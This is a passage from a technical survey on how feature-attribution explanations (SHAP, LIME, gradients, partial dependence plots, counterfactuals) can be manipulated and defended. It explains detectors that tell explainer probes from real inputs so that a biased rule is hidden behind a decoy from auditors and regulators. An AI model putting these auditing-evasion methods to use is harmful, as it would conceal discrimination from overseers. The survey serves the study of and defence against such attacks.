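For a model $f$ with a single feature, the attribution at $x$ must equal $f(x)$ minus the average of $f$ over the background data. Take two models that both output 0 at $x$, one increasing there and the other decreasing. Changing each model only far from $x$ can bring both averages to −1, which gives both models an attribution of 1, or to 0, which gives both an attribution of 0. The attribution therefore does not determine whether the model is increasing or decreasing near $x$, and it can change while the model's behaviour near $x$ stays the same. With more features, the same construction works for a model that depends on only one of them.

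This result describes the worst case, and it applies to model families flexible enough to bend in this way, such as neural networks, but not to linear models. To see whether ordinary training avoids the problem, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested how well attributions showed which direction to change a feature in, and whether the model was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in nearly every case. Simpler methods such as the gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

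The gradient's success here is consistent with Anders and colleagues' finding that it can be set almost at will, because the two results concern different questions. The gradient correctly describes how the model responds to tiny changes in one feature. Anders and colleagues manipulate it by choosing how the model responds to changes that no real person could make.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing directly whether a feature matters, by running the model many times on inputs near $x$. For models whose output cannot change too quickly, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would show whether any of ten features matters, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. In the worst case, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The inputs also have to preserve the relationships between features in the real data. In the manipulated bank model, raising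 a refused woman's income by 0.01 while leaving her taxes unchanged adds 4 to her score and gets her the loan. If her taxes rise with her income, as they would in reality, her score rises by 0.001 and she is still refused.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that correlated features can make a feature ranking unreliable even when nobody manipulates anything. If two features are correlated, the same training procedure run with different random seeds may produce one model that relies more on the first feature and another that relies more on the second. No ranking can then match every model, stay the same for all of them, and put every pair of features in order. The proof takes a few lines, because whichever feature a fixed ranking places higher, one of the two models relies more on the other feature. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer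 in the proof language Lean. They also show that conditional SHAP has the same problem when the features have equal causal effects.

How much the theorem matters depends on how often retraining reverses a ranking in practice. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68%. For two closely correlated features in a breast cancer dataset, the order reversed between models 48% of the time, which is close to chance. Models trained from different seeds usually disagree on some decisions, so they match each other less closely than the models in the theorem about gradients. But they need no special training, so a provider could retrain a few times and keep the model with the most convenient explanation.

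One proposed remedy is to average the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and to report a tie where two features are interchangeable. Averaging brought the rate of reversals below 1%. However, the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which can differ from what the deployed model does, and a refused applicant usually wants to know about the deployed model.

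## Models that behave differently when an explainer probes them

LIME and SHAP explain a model by running it on altered inputs, many of which look nothing like a real case. A provider can therefore produce a misleading explanation without training a network towards it, by building a model that checks whether an input looks real and applies one rule if it does and another if it does not. Volkswagen used the same principle in its diesel cars, whose software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and cut emissions only then.

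### Telling probes from real inputs

LIME's altered inputs, or probes, are the easier ones to recognise. For tabular data, LIME can add random noise to every feature, so a defendant aged 34 with two previous offences might become one aged 34.6 with 1.3 previous offences. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) plotted real defendants' records together with LIME-style probes in two dimensions. The probes were clearly distributed differently from the records, even though a two-dimensional plot discards much of the information in the data.

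SHAP's probes contain no noise, because the replacement values come from background data. A model can detect them only from unusual combinations of features, such as a 19-year-old with 25 previous offences, which are a weaker signal than noise. If SHAP changes only a defendant's race, the result could easily describe a real person, and a model that classifies this input as a probe will probably misclassify some real defendants too.

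### A biased rule behind a harmless one

The model that Slack and colleagues built has three parts: a biased rule, a harmless rule, and a detector that chooses between them.

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f_{\text{biased}}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real,} \\ f_{\text{decoy}}(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The detector is an ordinary classifier trained on examples of real inputs and probes. The harmless rule depends on a decoy, a feature unrelated to race or gender. Since most of the inputs an explainer tries are probes, its explanation mainly describes the harmless rule.

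For SHAP, one can work out the effect exactly in an idealised case. Suppose there are ten features, the detector recognises every mixed input, and the average output over the background data is 0.5 under either rule. Take a defendant for whom the biased rule gives 1. If the decoy rule also gives 1, the decoy gets an attribution of 0.5 and every other feature gets zero, including race. If the decoy rule gives 0, the calculation differs in only one place from a calculation for the decoy rule alone: the output for the complete, real input is 1 instead of 0. In the Shapley formula, that output has a weight of 1/10 for each feature, so the extra 1 spreads evenly:

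$$\phi_{\text{race}} = \tfrac{1}{10} = 0.1, \qquad \phi_{\text{decoy}} = (0 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{10} = -0.4.$$

The decoy has the largest absolute attribution. Race decided the case, but it gets an attribution of 0.1, the same as each of the eight features that neither rule uses.

### What happened on three datasets

Slack and colleagues chose biased rules that were as discriminatory as possible. The rules for COMPAS (6,172 defendants in Florida) and Communities and Crime (1,994 places in the United States) used only race, and the rule for German Credit (1,000 loan applicants) used only gender. The decoy was an artificial feature in the first two datasets and the loan rate as a percentage of income in German Credit. They kept a tenth of each dataset for testing.

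The results below are for one decoy. "Agreement" measures how closely the manipulated model follows the biased rule on the held-out cases.

| Dataset | LIME ranks the decoy first | Agreement, model built against LIME | SHAP no longer ranks the sensitive feature first | Agreement, model built against SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
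| German Credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

The attack on LIME changed the explanations without changing any of the held-out decisions. For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 under the original rule and 0.0 under the manipulated model, while the weight of the decoy feature went from 0.0 to 0.42.

The attack is less effective against SHAP. SHAP still ranked the sensitive feature first for 16% of the defendants and 15% of the loan applicants, although the paper's introduction states that neither method flagged that feature as important for any test case. When the harmless rule combined two decoys, the attack removed race from first place in only 67% of cases on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's requirement that attributions add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread them over several features when no single one is the most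 informative.

The models built to fool SHAP also changed many decisions. On the Communities and Crime dataset, SHAP never ranked race first, but the model departed from the biased rule in a quarter of the held-out cases. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) describes the manipulated models as having near-perfect fidelity, but this is true only of those built to fool LIME.

Those departures can only come from real inputs that the detector mistook for probes, because the model otherwise applies the biased rule. The detector must have misclassified more than 25% of the real inputs, since the two rules will sometimes agree by chance. If they agree half the time, it misclassified about half of the real communities. For those communities the decoy determined the output, so an explanation that ranked it first was correct. The SHAP experiment is therefore good evidence that a provider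 can hide a biased rule from an auditor, but much weaker evidence that it can do so while keeping the decisions that rule would make.

The biased rules were also unusually simple. A real lender's model would use many features, and the experiment does not show how well the method hides the influence of one feature among several.

### How good the detector has to be

Slack and colleagues trained detectors of varying quality on COMPAS to test how much the attack depends on the detector. They scored each detector by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if the detector catches most probes and raises few false alarms. When the detector was poor, both LIME and SHAP correctly ranked race first. SHAP began to fail at an F1 of about 0.45, but it declined gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race completely. LIME began to fail at a higher F1, but the failure was abrupt, and it was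 very vulnerable above 0.8. Chauhan and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original code and obtained nearly the same results.

An auditor gains little by adjusting an explainer's settings. The attack on LIME worked equally well when Slack and colleagues varied the width of the neighbourhood or the distance measure, and the attack on SHAP still worked when they changed the number of reference inputs. Switching to the other explainer helped more. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, while those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. However, a provider who expects both explainers could try to train a detector on both kinds of probe.

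### Partial dependence plots in insurance

Partial dependence plots, which are used in insurance regulation, have the same weakness. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the insurance regulators of the US states, has issued guidance on reviewing insurers' pricing models. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) reports that, under this guidance, insurers with tree-based models should submit plots of how each variable relates to the predicted outcome, such as the number of claims, and give a rational explanation for the relationship. An insurer that charges some age groups more than it can justify would benefit from a flatter curve for age, because the plot would then show less difference between the groups.

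A plot for age relies on many drivers who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old who has held a licence for 40 years. The manipulated model uses a detector to find these cases and gives them whatever output brings the average to the desired level. Let $T$ be the height that the provider wants at a certain age, $\lambda$ the share of cases at that age that the detector classifies as unrealistic, and $\rho$ the average original prediction for the rest. The unrealistic cases must then receive the output

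$$\gamma = \frac{T - (1-\lambda)\rho}{\lambda}.$$

Suppose the model predicts 0.30 claims a year for realistic 20-year-olds, and the insurer wants the plot to show 0.12. If 80% of the cases are unrealistic, the model must output $(0.12 - 0.06)/0.8 = 0.075$ for them, which is plausible. If only half are unrealistic, it must output $(0.12 - 0.15)/0.5 = -0.06$, a negative number of claims that anyone checking would notice. Xin and colleagues list such out-of-range outputs as a limitation of their method. The more closely age is tied to other features, the larger the unrealistic share $\lambda$ tends to be, and the easier the manipulation becomes.

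Xin and colleagues tested the method on about 100,000 French motor policies, where the driver's age and years of holding a licence have a correlation of 0.92. A single manipulated model flattened the curves for both the driver's age and the vehicle's value. On COMPAS, a single model also flattened the curves for age and race, although age was less closely related to the other features there. They trained the detector only on values that occur in the data, so it could not rely on impossible values such as fractional ages. They suspect that such values account for part of the earlier success against LIME.

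In this attack, a detector that classifies more inputs as unrealistic makes the plot easier to control, but it also changes the predictions for more real customers. Xin and colleagues say their models retain almost all of the original predictions. In a simulation with six features, where each pair had a correlation of only 0.3, the models retained an average of 92%. The manipulation flattened the plotted curve for a feature that mattered and gave a steep slope to one that had no effect. The attack therefore does not need strong correlations, but changing 8% of an insurer's prices could attract attention.

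Plotting a separate curve for each person, known as an individual conditional expectation curve, instead of only the average can expose the manipulation. In the COMPAS example, the full set of curves revealed odd jumps after the attack. Curves for the 10th and 90th percentiles hid most of this evidence. Xin and colleagues think a more careful attack might hide the jumps too, and they advise against using partial dependence plots to show that a model does not discriminate. They assume that the regulator cannot read the insurer's code, where a separate detector would be easy to find. An insurer could avoid having a separate detector by training one ordinary model to imitate the whole system, but it would then have less control over the plots.

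### Counterfactual explanations with a hidden shortcut

Counterfactual explanations can be manipulated in a different way, which depends on where the search for an explanation starts. Many methods, including that of Wachter and colleagues, start from the applicant's own data and change it step by step in whichever direction improves the objective. Such a search can stop at a solution that is better than the alternatives close to it but much further from the applicant's data than necessary.

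Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, consider an auditor who uses this search to compare men and women. The cost of a counterfactual is the distance between the applicant's data and the suggested change, and the auditor accepts the model as fair if the average cost is similar for refused applicants in both groups:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{women}}\bigl[d(x, A(x))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{men}}\bigl[d(x, A(x))\bigr]\,\right| \le \tau,$$

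where $A(x)$ is the counterfactual that the search finds and $\tau$ is the largest acceptable gap. The provider trains the model together with a small shift $\delta$. If the search starts from the real data, men and women get equally demanding advice. If it starts from $x + \delta$, it finds a much cheaper change. The provider can then add $\delta$ to the data of male applicants and give only them the cheap advice. In one illustration, the shift consists of changing a man's age by half a year.

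On Communities and Crime, with the method of Wachter and colleagues, the average cost was 35.7 for communities with a Black majority and 35.3 for the others, so an auditor would see almost no difference. With the shift, the cost for the second group fell by a factor of 20, to 1.8. With three other search methods, it fell by factors of 2.3 to 4.5, though for one of them the unshifted costs already differed by 7 points, which an auditor might notice. On German Credit, the factors were about 2, but some of the reported figures are inconsistent. For one method, the costs are given as 10.5 and 14.0 but the gap between them as only 0.06. The Communities and Crime results are therefore stronger evidence.

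The manipulated models were about as accurate as the original in most cases, and 3.3 percentage points less accurate in the worst case. Slack and colleagues do not report how many decisions changed.

Unlike the other attacks, this one makes explanations misleading about inputs close to real ones. A small change that would have altered the decision was available to the favoured group, but the search failed to find it. A method guaranteed to return the nearest counterfactual would have found it, which is why Slack and colleagues call for explanations with such guarantees.

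They also tested three simpler remedies against the method of Wachter and colleagues on Communities and Crime. Adding random noise to the starting point reduced the advantage from a factor of 20 to 1.2. Removing features from the search made the manipulation less effective, with little effect on accuracy. Using a network with a quarter of the parameters also made it less effective, but accuracy fell from about 80% to 72%. For the test with fewer features, they trained a new manipulated model each time, so the provider had adapted to the defence. They seem to have done the same for the noisy start, since the models in that test differ in accuracy and in the size of the shift. The manipulated model that best withstood the noisy start was only 75% accurate, compared with 81% for an unmanipulated model. Testing against a provider that has adapted gives stronger evidence than testing against an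 old attack, although these tests cover only one way of training the model.

### Defences for LIME and SHAP

Providers often know in advance what an auditor will do. Slack and colleagues (2021) note that agencies tend to publish their tests, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does. A defence should therefore be tested against a provider who designed the model with that defence in mind.

An auditor can look for the switch between the two rules. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) compares the model's output for each probe with its outputs for similar real cases. If many of the outputs are unusual given their neighbours, the auditor may suspect manipulation and can discard the probes that produced them before computing the explanation. This works well when a model switches from race to an unrelated decoy, because the two rules will disagree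 on a large share of the probes. A provider who knows about the check could choose a harmless rule that agrees more often with the biased one near real data, but the explanation would then reveal more of the biased rule. The check therefore limits how much the provider can hide.

Because LIME and SHAP fail at different levels of detector quality, Chauhan and colleagues instead combine them by multiplying the two attributions for each feature, and call the result SHLIME. On COMPAS, SHLIME's score for identifying race stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 reached about 0.75, and then declined more gradually than LIME's.

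This does not show that SHLIME is robust. Chauhan and colleagues used detectors trained against LIME or SHAP separately, and they acknowledge that they cannot compare the methods fairly without a detector trained against the combination. Multiplying the two attributions is also questionable. If either explainer gives race a zero, the product is zero, so a provider may need to defeat only one of them. LIME's weight for race was 0.0 in the example above. If both attributions are negative, their product is positive and no longer shows the direction of the effect.

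### Explaining a model from its recorded decisions

A more fundamental remedy is to stop using probes. An auditor with a list of real cases and the model's decisions on them can test which features predict those decisions. The model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs then does not affect the explanation.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, use this idea to score existing explanations. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well.) Their measure, AXE, takes the features that an explanation ranks highest for each real case and finds the other real cases most similar on those features alone. It then predicts the model's decision from its decisions in those neighbouring cases. The score is the share of correct predictions. If race determines the decisions, an explanation that ranks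 race highest should score close to 1, while one that ranks an unrelated decoy highest should score lower.

They built ten manipulated models with the method from the 2020 experiment, some against LIME and some against SHAP, and wrote competing explanations for each by hand. In all ten cases, AXE gave the highest score to the explanation that named the sensitive feature. These explanations scored between 0.955 and 1, while those that named a decoy scored between 0.68 and 0.77. Two existing measures, which alter the inputs and track the change in output, were less reliable. One failed to rank the correct explanation above the others in three of the ten cases, and the other failed in seven.

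The high scores may also partly reflect an easier test. Race alone predicted 98.5% of the decisions of one model built to fool SHAP on Communities and Crime, while in the original experiment such a model agreed with the race rule in only 75% of cases. The newer models therefore seem to have followed the biased rule more closely, which would make the sensitive feature easier to identify. AXE also only ranks the explanations it receives, so someone who has only a misleading SHAP explanation would get a mediocre score and no indication of which feature is missing.

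Rule of Thumb, from Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, produces an explanation of its own from the recorded decisions. It fits one function $f_j$ to each feature so that their sum approximates the model's output $C(x)$, even when some of the features are hidden:

$$C(x) \approx F\Bigl(\sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_j) + G\Bigr) \quad \text{for every subset } J \text{ of the features.}$$

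$G$ is the best guess when all features are hidden, and $F$ converts the sum into a probability if the model makes yes-or-no decisions. During fitting, the method hides features at random, so each $f_j$ must be useful without the others. The attribution for feature $j$ is $f_j(x_j)$, which represents how much one should revise a prediction of the decision on learning that the feature has the value $x_j$.

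In ten tests with models manipulated in the same way, Rule of Thumb ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89% of cases in every test, and in 100% of cases in six of them. LIME and SHAP ranked it first in more than 5% of cases only once.

Rule of Thumb can also explain systems that an auditor cannot query. Rawal and colleagues repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings by the news organisation The Markup, which had trained a stand-in model on collected listings and explained that model with SHAP. Several stand-ins were about equally accurate, at 69% to 72%, but SHAP's ranking of the features after the first depended on which stand-in it explained. Rule of Thumb worked directly on the listings. Like The Markup's audit, it found that Amazon's own brands had an advantage. It also found that whether Amazon was the seller mattered.

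Both methods are almost guaranteed to succeed against the 2020 attack, because it changes outputs for inputs that neither method uses. Their results stay the same as long as the model's real decisions do. But neither paper tests a model designed to defeat AXE or Rule of Thumb, so the description of Rule of Thumb as "invulnerable to adversarial attacks" goes further than the evidence.

Such a provider would probably use correlated features. Like conditional Shapley values, AXE and Rule of Thumb can credit a feature that the model does not use. Suppose a bank's model decides by gender, and the bank's records also contain each applicant's title and a code derived from the first name. All three features would predict the decisions almost equally well. AXE would score an explanation that named the title nearly the same as one that named gender. Rule of Thumb would probably divide the importance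 among the three, and adding more near-copies would shrink gender's share further. The bank could add such features without changing any decisions or building a detector. An auditor could respond by grouping related features before computing the explanation, but would first have to know which ones stand in for gender.

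## Small input changes that alter the explanation but not the prediction

An explanation can also change when the model stays fixed and the input changes slightly. Suppose a bank judges couples by the higher of their two incomes, so its model is $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$. For incomes of 1.00 and 0.99, the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), because a slight rise in the first income raises the output and a slight rise in the second does not. Raising the second income to 1.01 increases the output by only 0.01 but changes the gradient to (0, 1), which shifts the whole attribution from one person to the other.

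The explanation can change even when the output does not. For couples with incomes of (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), the model outputs exactly 1.00 in both cases, but the gradients are again (1, 0) and (0, 1), respectively.

### Changes that scramble an explanation

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for changes of this kind in photographs. For an image $x$, they looked for a change $\delta$ that solves

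$$\max_{\delta}\; D\bigl(\phi(f,x),\, \phi(f,x+\delta)\bigr) \quad \text{subject to } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i,$$

where $D$ measures how different the two explanations are and the predicted class has to stay the same. They took 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and three explanation methods: the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference image backwards through the network. One version of the search lowered the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest, and another moved the heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible. Each search took 300 small steps and kept the most altered explanation among the images that still had the original class. The class was therefore unchanged by design, but the network's confidence hardly changed either.

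When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the 1,000 pixels ranked most important before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average. This measure is strict, since 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of such an image, and the noise left the overall shape of the heatmaps largely intact. The deliberate searches changed the explanations much more. In one photograph of a lorry, they moved the focus of the explanation to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

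### Changes that produce a chosen explanation

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) kept the network fixed and changed only the image to make its explanation match a target. They minimised a sum of errors in the explanation and the output, almost the same sum that Anders and colleagues later used to retrain networks.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested six methods: the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution, which is a variant of backpropagation with learned patterns. For each method, they drew 100 random ImageNet images and altered each one to make its explanation match that of another random image. A picture of a dog, for example, received the heatmap of a cat. The new explanations closely resembled their targets, and the altered images looked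 almost the same as the originals. No classification changed, and the median change in the vector of class probabilities was on the order of 0.001. The gradient was similarly easy to manipulate on three other network designs.

These manipulations change the decisions much less than the retraining experiments did. But they have to be repeated for every image, whereas a retrained network gives misleading explanations for new images too.

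### Why a small step can turn the gradient

If $H$ is the matrix of the model's second derivatives, a small change $\delta$ in the input changes the gradient by about $H\delta$. A linear model has $H = 0$, so its gradient never changes. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate the role of dimension with the next simplest case, $S = g(w^\top x)$, in which a curved function follows a weighted sum. Every component of the gradient then changes by the same proportion,

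$$\frac{w^\top\delta\; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}.$$

If $\delta$ moves each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w^\top\delta$ is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to grow with the number of inputs. Many imperceptible changes can therefore add up to a large one. But this model cannot explain the experiments by itself, because every component of the explanation changes by the same proportion, leaving the relative importance of the inputs unchanged. The ranking can change only if the function curves in more than one direction, as a network with hidden layers does.

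Dombrowski and colleagues describe that bending geometrically. The inputs that receive the same output as $x$ form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. A small step along the surface hardly turns the perpendicular if the surface is nearly flat, but can turn it a long way if the surface curves sharply. On a circle of radius 100, a step of 0.01 turns the perpendicular by 0.0001 radians, while on a circle of radius 0.01 the same step turns it by 1 radian, or about 57 degrees.

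Their theorem makes this exact for $h$, the gradient scaled to length one. For two nearby inputs $p$ and $p_0$ with the same output,

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p,p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d(p,p_0).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature in the neighbourhood, $d$ is the distance along the surface and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The number $\beta$ describes the network's activation function. Most image networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values alone. ReLU has a corner at zero, so surfaces of equal output have corners too. The function

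$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\bigl(1+e^{\beta z}\bigr)$$

rounds off the corner, and a smaller $\beta$ makes it rounder. ReLU is the limit as $\beta$ goes to infinity, where the bound becomes infinite as well.

The theorem gives an upper bound on how far an explanation can move, but it does not imply that a manipulator can move the explanation of every input. A surface can have one sharp corner near an input and be flat everywhere else, and a couple with incomes of 1.00 and 0.50 keeps the gradient (1, 0) under any small change. The evidence that many images can be manipulated comes from the experiments.

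### Smoothing the explanation

The bound suggests a remedy, which is to keep the original network for predictions but compute the explanation from a copy with a small $\beta$. The couple's model shows the effect, because $\max(x_1,x_2) = x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Replacing ReLU with softplus gives these gradients:

| $\beta$ | Incomes 1.00 and 0.99 | Incomes 1.00 and 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| infinite (ReLU) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
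| 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) |
| 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |

On the manipulated photographs, lowering softplus's $\beta$ restored the original explanation for all six methods, and a value around 1 worked well. SmoothGrad, which uses noisy copies of the image, had a similar effect. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that softplus and SmoothGrad are equivalent for a one-layer network with a suitable kind of noise. Softplus needs only one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

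They also tested a manipulator who knows about the smoothing and attacks the smoothed explanation directly. The smoothed explanations ended up much further from the manipulator's targets than unsmoothed ones did, so smoothing makes manipulation harder but doesn't rule it out.

### When a changed explanation is correct

Both of the couple's original explanations are right, because the model responds to the first income at (1.00, 0.99) and to the second at (1.00, 1.01). When a model's sensitivity changes sharply between two nearby inputs, a faithful explanation has to change too. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly argue that the gradient correctly describes their network's sensitivity at both images, and that the two heatmaps differ because the network itself is fragile.

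This objection is sound, but it defends the gradient only as a description of very small changes. Suppose the couple wants to know what a rise of 0.5 in either income would do. At (1.00, 0.99), it would raise the output by 0.50 if the first person received it and by 0.49 if the second did. At (1.00, 1.01), the figures are 0.49 and 0.50. The two cases are practically the same for changes of this size, and assigning everything to one person is misleading in both. The manipulated photographs were probably similar. Smoothing recovered their original heatmaps, which suggests that the network's behaviour over a slightly wider neighbourhood had changed little. A doctor who wants to know which region of a scan matters needs an answer at that wider scale.

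An unstable explanation reflects the model's behavior if the effects it reports have really changed, and is the explainer's fault if they have not. Altering the features and observing the output can show which is the case. LIME's random sampling is a clear example of a fault in the explainer, because it can change the explanation while the input and the model are both fixed. Instability is also harder to attribute to the model for methods such as LRP and guided backpropagation. The gradient is correct by definition as a measure of local sensitivity, but no comparable definition guarantees that these methods are correct for both the original and the altered image.

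Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that the usual tests confuse instability in the explanation with instability in the model. These tests count inputs as similar if they look alike, even though the model may respond to them very differently. For one image, the model misclassified about half of the copies made by adding random noise of at most 0.05 to each pixel value, and 85% when the limit was 0.06. Kiourti and colleagues instead count two inputs as similar only if they are close, have the same predicted class, and get nearly the same score for that class. They train a separate generative network for each image to produce such inputs. Their measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order for well-trained and badly trained versions of a model, while an older measure did not.

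Requiring similar outputs still does not fully separate the explainer's effect from the model's. The outputs for the couple's two cases are only 0.01 apart, so this measure would penalize the explainer for the change in the gradient, even though the gradient is correct in both cases. The experiments also allowed the score, before conversion to a probability, to change by as much as 5. With the other scores fixed, that can change the odds of the predicted class by a factor of about 150.

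### What smoothing costs

A smoothed explanation describes a smoothed version of the model. In the table above, $\beta = 1$ gives each person half of the credit, but the bank's model responds only to the higher income. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues call this difference the "explanation gap" (*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, 2025). They argue that much of the apparent noise in a network's gradient reflects real sharp changes in its function. To test this, they trained networks that differed only in how rounded their activation functions were. On three image collections, the networks with rounder activation functions had smoother gradients, as expected if the noise comes from the network.

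Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that SmoothGrad explanations can become less faithful as they become more robust. Some smoothing can still improve both. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) gradually increased SmoothGrad's noise on images of digits. The explanations became steadily less sensitive to changes in the input, while their error in describing the network's behaviour first fell and then rose.

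In the comparison by Kiourti and colleagues, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method and the least faithful. However, their faithfulness test replaced large sets of pixels with baseline values. This probably favours methods such as Integrated Gradients, which multiply by each pixel's distance from a baseline, over SmoothGrad, which describes the effects of small changes.

### Bounds for methods that remove features

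SHAP is much steadier than the gradient on the couple's model. With (0, 0) as the baseline, its attributions are (0.505, 0.495) for incomes of 1.00 and 0.99, and (0.50, 0.51) for incomes of 1.00 and 1.01. The two people swap order, but neither attribution changes by more than 0.015. SHAP uses differences between outputs, and the outputs change gradually even where the slope jumps.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a general version of this for methods that remove features and observe the output. They assume that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs, and that its size never exceeds $B$. Then

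$$\|\phi(f,x) - \phi(f,x')\| \;\le\; G \cdot K \cdot \|x - x'\|,$$

with constants that depend on the method:

| Choice | Constant |
|---|---|
| Missing features take baseline values or independent background values | $G = L$ |
| Missing features take values that fit the known ones (conditional replacement) | $G = L + 2BM$ |
| Shapley value, or removal of one feature at a time | $K = 2\sqrt{d}$ |
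| RISE, which averages the output over random masks that keep the feature | $K = \sqrt{d}$ |

The number $M$ limits how quickly the likely replacement values change as the known features change. It is zero for independent features and can be very large when one feature almost determines another. If taxes nearly determine income, a slight change in recorded taxes shifts the whole range of plausible incomes. Conditional replacement therefore has a weaker guarantee against changes to the input, but it is safer against changes to the model, as the switches showed. Lin and colleagues prove a matching bound for model changes that depends only on how much the two models differ on real data.

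The bound can be useful for tabular data. With 20 features, $2\sqrt{d}$ is about 9. If a given small change in the input never moves a loan model's output by more than 0.01, it moves the SHAP attributions by at most about 0.09, measured as the root of the summed squared changes. The limit on the output has to hold for all inputs, including the impossible ones that SHAP creates. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, $d$ is about 150,000 and the multiplier is 776, so the guarantee is very weak. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often far too loose. The gradient has no such bound unless it changes gradually, and in a ReLU network it changes abruptly.

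Since $L$ is a property of the model, the surest way to get stable attributions is to train a more stable model. Lin and colleagues found that SHAP's attributions became more robust when they trained networks with a stronger penalty on large weights. For gradient methods, *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proposes a training penalty that makes the function smoother. Smoothing only the explanation makes it describe a different model from the one that makes the decisions. Training a new model avoids this mismatch, but can change the decisions.

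### Certified explanations

A certificate is a guarantee for one particular input. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, provide one for each pixel. They mark a pixel as important if it is in the top $K$ per cent of the heatmap, and repeat this for 100 noisy copies of the image. If a statistical test shows that the pixel would get the same mark more than 75% of the time, they certify it. Otherwise they leave it undecided. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.15$, the certified mark is guaranteed, at a confidence level of 99.9%, for every change to the image up to a distance of

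$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.75) \approx 0.10,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The guarantee covers the map of majority marks, not the original heatmap.

Anani and colleagues applied this to 12 methods, five ImageNet classifiers and 100 images. When they computed heatmaps over the input pixels for one standard network, methods such as the gradient and Integrated Gradients had almost no certified pixels. RISE had the most, followed by LRP.

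The guaranteed distance is small. It is a total over the whole image, and the random noise in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiment is a distance of about 12 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A certificate can also be uninformative. The gradient at the network's last layer had many certified pixels because it produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. When Anani and colleagues combined four photographs into one image, those pixels identified the photograph containing the predicted object no better than chance. RISE and LRP did well on this test too, so their stability is more meaningful.

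*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) gives a guarantee against attackers who alter at most $T$ features to change the prediction. It applies to classifiers that take a vote over many random groups of features. An altered feature can affect only the votes of groups that include it, so the attacker must alter features that influence many votes. The explanation is therefore guaranteed to rank at least a certain number of the altered features among the most important. This helps to expose an attack on the prediction, but the guarantee does not cover attacks that leave the prediction unchanged.

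### Who would alter an input

The manipulator needs control over the input, some knowledge of the model, and a recipient who acts on the explanation and not only on the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a heatmap to decide where to biopsy a tumour. The diagnosis could be correct while the altered heatmap leads the doctor to sample the wrong place. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, stress that an attacker's best strategy depends on the recipient's expertise and the explanation's purpose. An experienced radiologist might notice that the heatmap points to healthy tissue, but someone who cannot read the scan would have to rely on the heatmap.

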